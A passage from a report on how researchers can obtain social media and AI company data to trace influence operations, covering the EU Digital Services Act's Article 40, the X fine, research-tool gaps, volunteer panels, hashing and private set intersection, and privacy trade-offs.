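Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research API, a channel through which programs request data, in 2023 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). In April 2026, X replaced its $200 entry-level plan with charges for each use (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). The new plan allows customers to fetch at most 3 million posts a month, according to X. Fetching a campaign the size of FiveThirtyEight's archive of IRA tweets would use nearly all of that allowance, leaving a researcher almost no room for posts from genuine accounts to compare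 it with.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to some of this data. Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. It covers research into "systemic risks", which include harm to elections, and has separate rules for public and non-public data:

| | Public data: Article 40(12) | Non-public data: Article 40(4) |
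|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since 2023 | Since October 2025 |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the EU country where the platform is established |
| Must the researcher belong to an institution? | No | Yes |
| Must the researcher live in the EU? | No | No |

Under both rules, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect personal data, according to the European Commission (2025).

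X's handling of researchers' requests for public data contributed to the first fine under the Digital Services Act. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the Commission's evidence. For five months after the rule took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7 percent, and the company mentioned only three employees who assessed requests, all part-time. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for this and two other breaches (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The researcher-access failures accounted for €40 million.

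In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to give eligible researchers free access to public data. X also agreed to stop prohibiting them from scraping (collecting public pages with a program). According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months to carry out the plan, which the board of national regulators had judged insufficient. X is also challenging the fine in court, partly on the ground that the Commission read Article 40(12) too broadly, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-120/26* (2026). Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government has said it will join the challenge.

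Approval does not guarantee useful data. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) tested Meta's and TikTok's research tools. They ran their own accounts during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, recorded the posts the apps recommended, and requested the same posts through the tools. Meta's minimum follower count alone excluded 49.35 percent of the Instagram posts. That minimum would often exclude an operation's newest accounts.

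Between 17.7 and 23.3 percent of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because TikTok had removed them for breaking its rules. The rate was roughly twice as high for political posts. An investigator who starts late may therefore find the most relevant posts gone. TikTok's tool also supplied only 32 of the 186 data fields that its website sends to a browser. Across the two platforms, the missing fields included labels for moderation and AI-made content.

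Non-public data is much harder to get. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe a request their team submitted on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. They wanted TikTok data about paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election, including records of people resharing posts outside TikTok, which could help trace a video from one platform to another. On 19 February 2026 the Irish regulator, which is responsible for TikTok, told them the request had failed five of the seven criteria. One reason was that the documents proving their university positions were not in one of the authority's official languages.

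By 19 May 2026 national regulators had received 49 applications for data access, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In a talk summarised in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said that regulators had approved none by mid-September.

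Weller also noted that researchers must apply separately for each platform. A team that wanted to follow one campaign across Facebook, X and Bing would need three approvals, and a single refusal could prevent the join. Even with all three, the team could not repeat the 2017 study, because Article 40 does not cover browsers. It does not cover ordinary web hosts either, so the Lakeport Herald's customer records would also be unavailable.

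The data-access rules will apply to ChatGPT by January 2027. The Commission designated it a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, after OpenAI reported around 159 million monthly EU users, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*. Researchers could then request data on how often ChatGPT cited Pravda sites to real users, which audits with invented questions cannot measure. It is much less certain that they could obtain suspected operators' prompts. ChatGPT is the first chatbot designated under the act, as Schumacher (2026) reports in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*, so researchers cannot yet use Article 40 to request Anthropic's logs.

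Britain has no equivalent yet. A 2025 law lets the government create a system for researcher access, but Boutopoulou writes that the government still has to settle the system's funding, governance and technical design.

### What 10,000 volunteers would see

Researchers can also ask the public for data. Members of a browsing panel install software that records the pages they visit. In data donation, people download their own records from a platform and give them to researchers. European data-protection law entitles people to a copy of these records.

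Panels are too small to record many visits to a campaign like the IRA's. At the 2017 rate of one person in 40,000 a day, a panel of 10,000 would record:

10,000 × 1/40,000 = 0.25 people a day

That is one person every four days, or about 53 over the 212 days of the Microsoft study. The panel would record someone who clicked on both the Facebook and the Twitter campaign on the same day about once every 55 years.

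Researchers with a seed list could at least recognise the 53 visits, but without one they would have to notice an occasional click on an unfamiliar page among everything else the panel read.

A panel would record far more if its software captured what appeared on the screen. Based on Facebook's estimates to the Senate, the feeds of 10,000 average American users would have contained about 96 IRA posts a day. But many people read Facebook in a phone app, which a browser extension cannot record. The platform may also object, as Facebook did in 2021 when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers used an extension to collect political ads.

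Exposure is also very uneven. In the survey by Eady and colleagues, one percent of respondents accounted for most of the exposures, so a panel's results could depend on whether a few such people agreed to join.

Data donation can include what people did on their phones, because a platform's own records cover activity in its app. Boutopoulou calls the current process fragmented and largely retrospective. Data donation therefore suits a study of last year's election better than a search for an operation that began this week.

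### Sharing less than the whole log

Companies can join some records without exchanging their logs. The simplest way is to exchange indicators, which are details such as a domain, an account name or a server address that may lead to the rest of an operation. The recipient searches its own data and shares only what it finds. Sharing an indicator still reveals whom the sender suspects, and a mistaken one can lead several companies to act against the same innocent person. If the sender publishes the indicators, the operators learn which details to change.

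A company can hide an indicator by hashing it. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length code. The same text always gives the same code, and nobody can calculate the text directly from the code. Two companies can therefore hash their lists of phone numbers and look for matching codes.

Anyone who receives a list of hashed phone numbers can recover nearly all of them by guessing. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, and a modern graphics card can hash all of them within seconds. The recipient can then look up each hash from the list in the results. A secret key added before hashing stops outsiders from doing this, but both companies need the key, so either can still work out the other's list.

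Hashing also requires exact matches. The codes for facebook.com/pg/blacktivists and facebook.com/blacktivists are unrelated, so the companies must agree on a standard address format before hashing. They also could not use near matches such as "pamela moore" for pamela_moore13.

Private set intersection solves the guessing problem by giving each company a secret of its own. It lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the others. In one common version, an AI company and a social platform first turn each entry into a number with the same public formula. Suppose a phone number on both lists becomes 4, the AI company's secret is 3, the platform's is 5, and both keep only remainders after dividing by 23:

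1. The AI company calculates 4³ = 64, which leaves 18, and sends 18 to the platform.
2. The platform raises 18 to the fifth power, which leaves 3.
3. The platform also calculates 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 12, and sends 12 to the AI company.
4. The AI company calculates 12³ = 1,728, which also leaves 3.

The results match because the order of the two powers doesn't matter. An entry that became 9 would end as 6 and match nothing. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secrets by trial and error, but real systems use numbers so large that this is impractical.

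Each company usually still learns the length of the other's list, and at least one learns which entries match. A dishonest participant could add a journalist's phone number to its list to find out whether the other company suspects her. Revealing only how many entries match helps, but the participant could still find out by running the comparison twice, once with her number and once without it.

Matching records across platforms does not prove that they belong to the same operation. Two companies may find logins from the same internet address, but if it belongs to a popular VPN, thousands of unrelated people may have used it.

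### Companies, Washington and Europe

Companies have given each other several good leads. In 2017, Facebook shared 450 accounts with Twitter, which used them as a starting point. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to "No Bell", and information from OpenAI helped Meta disrupt activity linked to the International Burke Institute. But these cases depended on one company choosing to contact another. Brandt argues that AI companies should issue threat reports routinely, as social media companies do, because AI companies can see activity that platforms and governments may miss.

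Brandt once directed the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, which is among the offices that the Trump administration closed or cut in 2025:

- In February the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force.
- The same month, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) put staff who worked on election disinformation on leave.
- In April the State Department closed the successor to its Global Engagement Center, which had tracked foreign propaganda.
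- In August the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced that it would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its core work elsewhere.

In 2024, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence attributed the Bucks County ballot video to Russian actors. They could use intelligence that no company or university had.

Administration officials defended some of the closures as protecting free speech. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the State Department office of working to censor Americans. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee made a similar charge about the EU's decision against X. Marsh and Seiling reply that the data-access part of that decision concerned public posts that anyone could already buy from X for $5,000 a month.

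European governments have kept or expanded their work. France's VIGINUM, founded in 2021, investigates foreign operations using public data. The EU's diplomatic service runs a Rapid Alert System that member states use to exchange warnings. In November 2025, the Commission announced a European Centre for Democratic Resilience to connect national efforts. Some agencies can also get private records, as Bavaria's BayLfV did from Doppelgänger's servers.

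### Lawful reading in the same logs

The 2017 browser log also recorded what people read about politics. Most visitors to the Blacktivist page presumably cared about police violence, and they had done nothing wrong. A list of their names would reveal their opinions but little about the IRA. European data-protection law specially protects information about political opinions for this reason.

Removing names may not be enough to protect people's identities. In 2006 AOL released search records with numbers in place of names, and The New York Times identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. The anonymisation in the 2017 log reduced this risk because it prevented long-term tracking.

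The argument for joining data is that each company otherwise has only part of the evidence. A platform may see fifty accounts posting ordinary opinions, while an AI company has the request that produced the text for all fifty. If neither shares anything, the platform may never connect the accounts, and the AI company may not know whether anyone posted the text.

Supporters of wider access add that refusing researchers access does little to protect privacy when companies already sell the same data. Bekavac and Palmieri make this argument about X, and it is convincing for public posts. It does not apply to private logins or browsing histories, which X did not sell. Goanta and Iamnitchi, although they were themselves rejected, think access to the most sensitive platform data should require strict safeguards.

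Investigators can avoid much of the conflict by starting with the operators. They can compare fifty suspicious accounts with an AI company's logs without a list of the accounts' readers. To measure the audience, each company could then do its own count of visits to the confirmed pages and share only totals, leaving out very small ones. Microsoft could have produced nearly all the study's main traffic figures this way, including the overlap between Facebook and Twitter, because one browser log covered both.

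Regulators have begun to demand such totals. In February 2026 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, ordered Meta, TikTok and X to provide data including how many users had seen harmful content. The companies challenged the demands in the High Court and lost in October, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026).

Totals can still be misused if nobody checks which pages are on the list. A government could add an opposition newspaper and learn how many people read it in each town.
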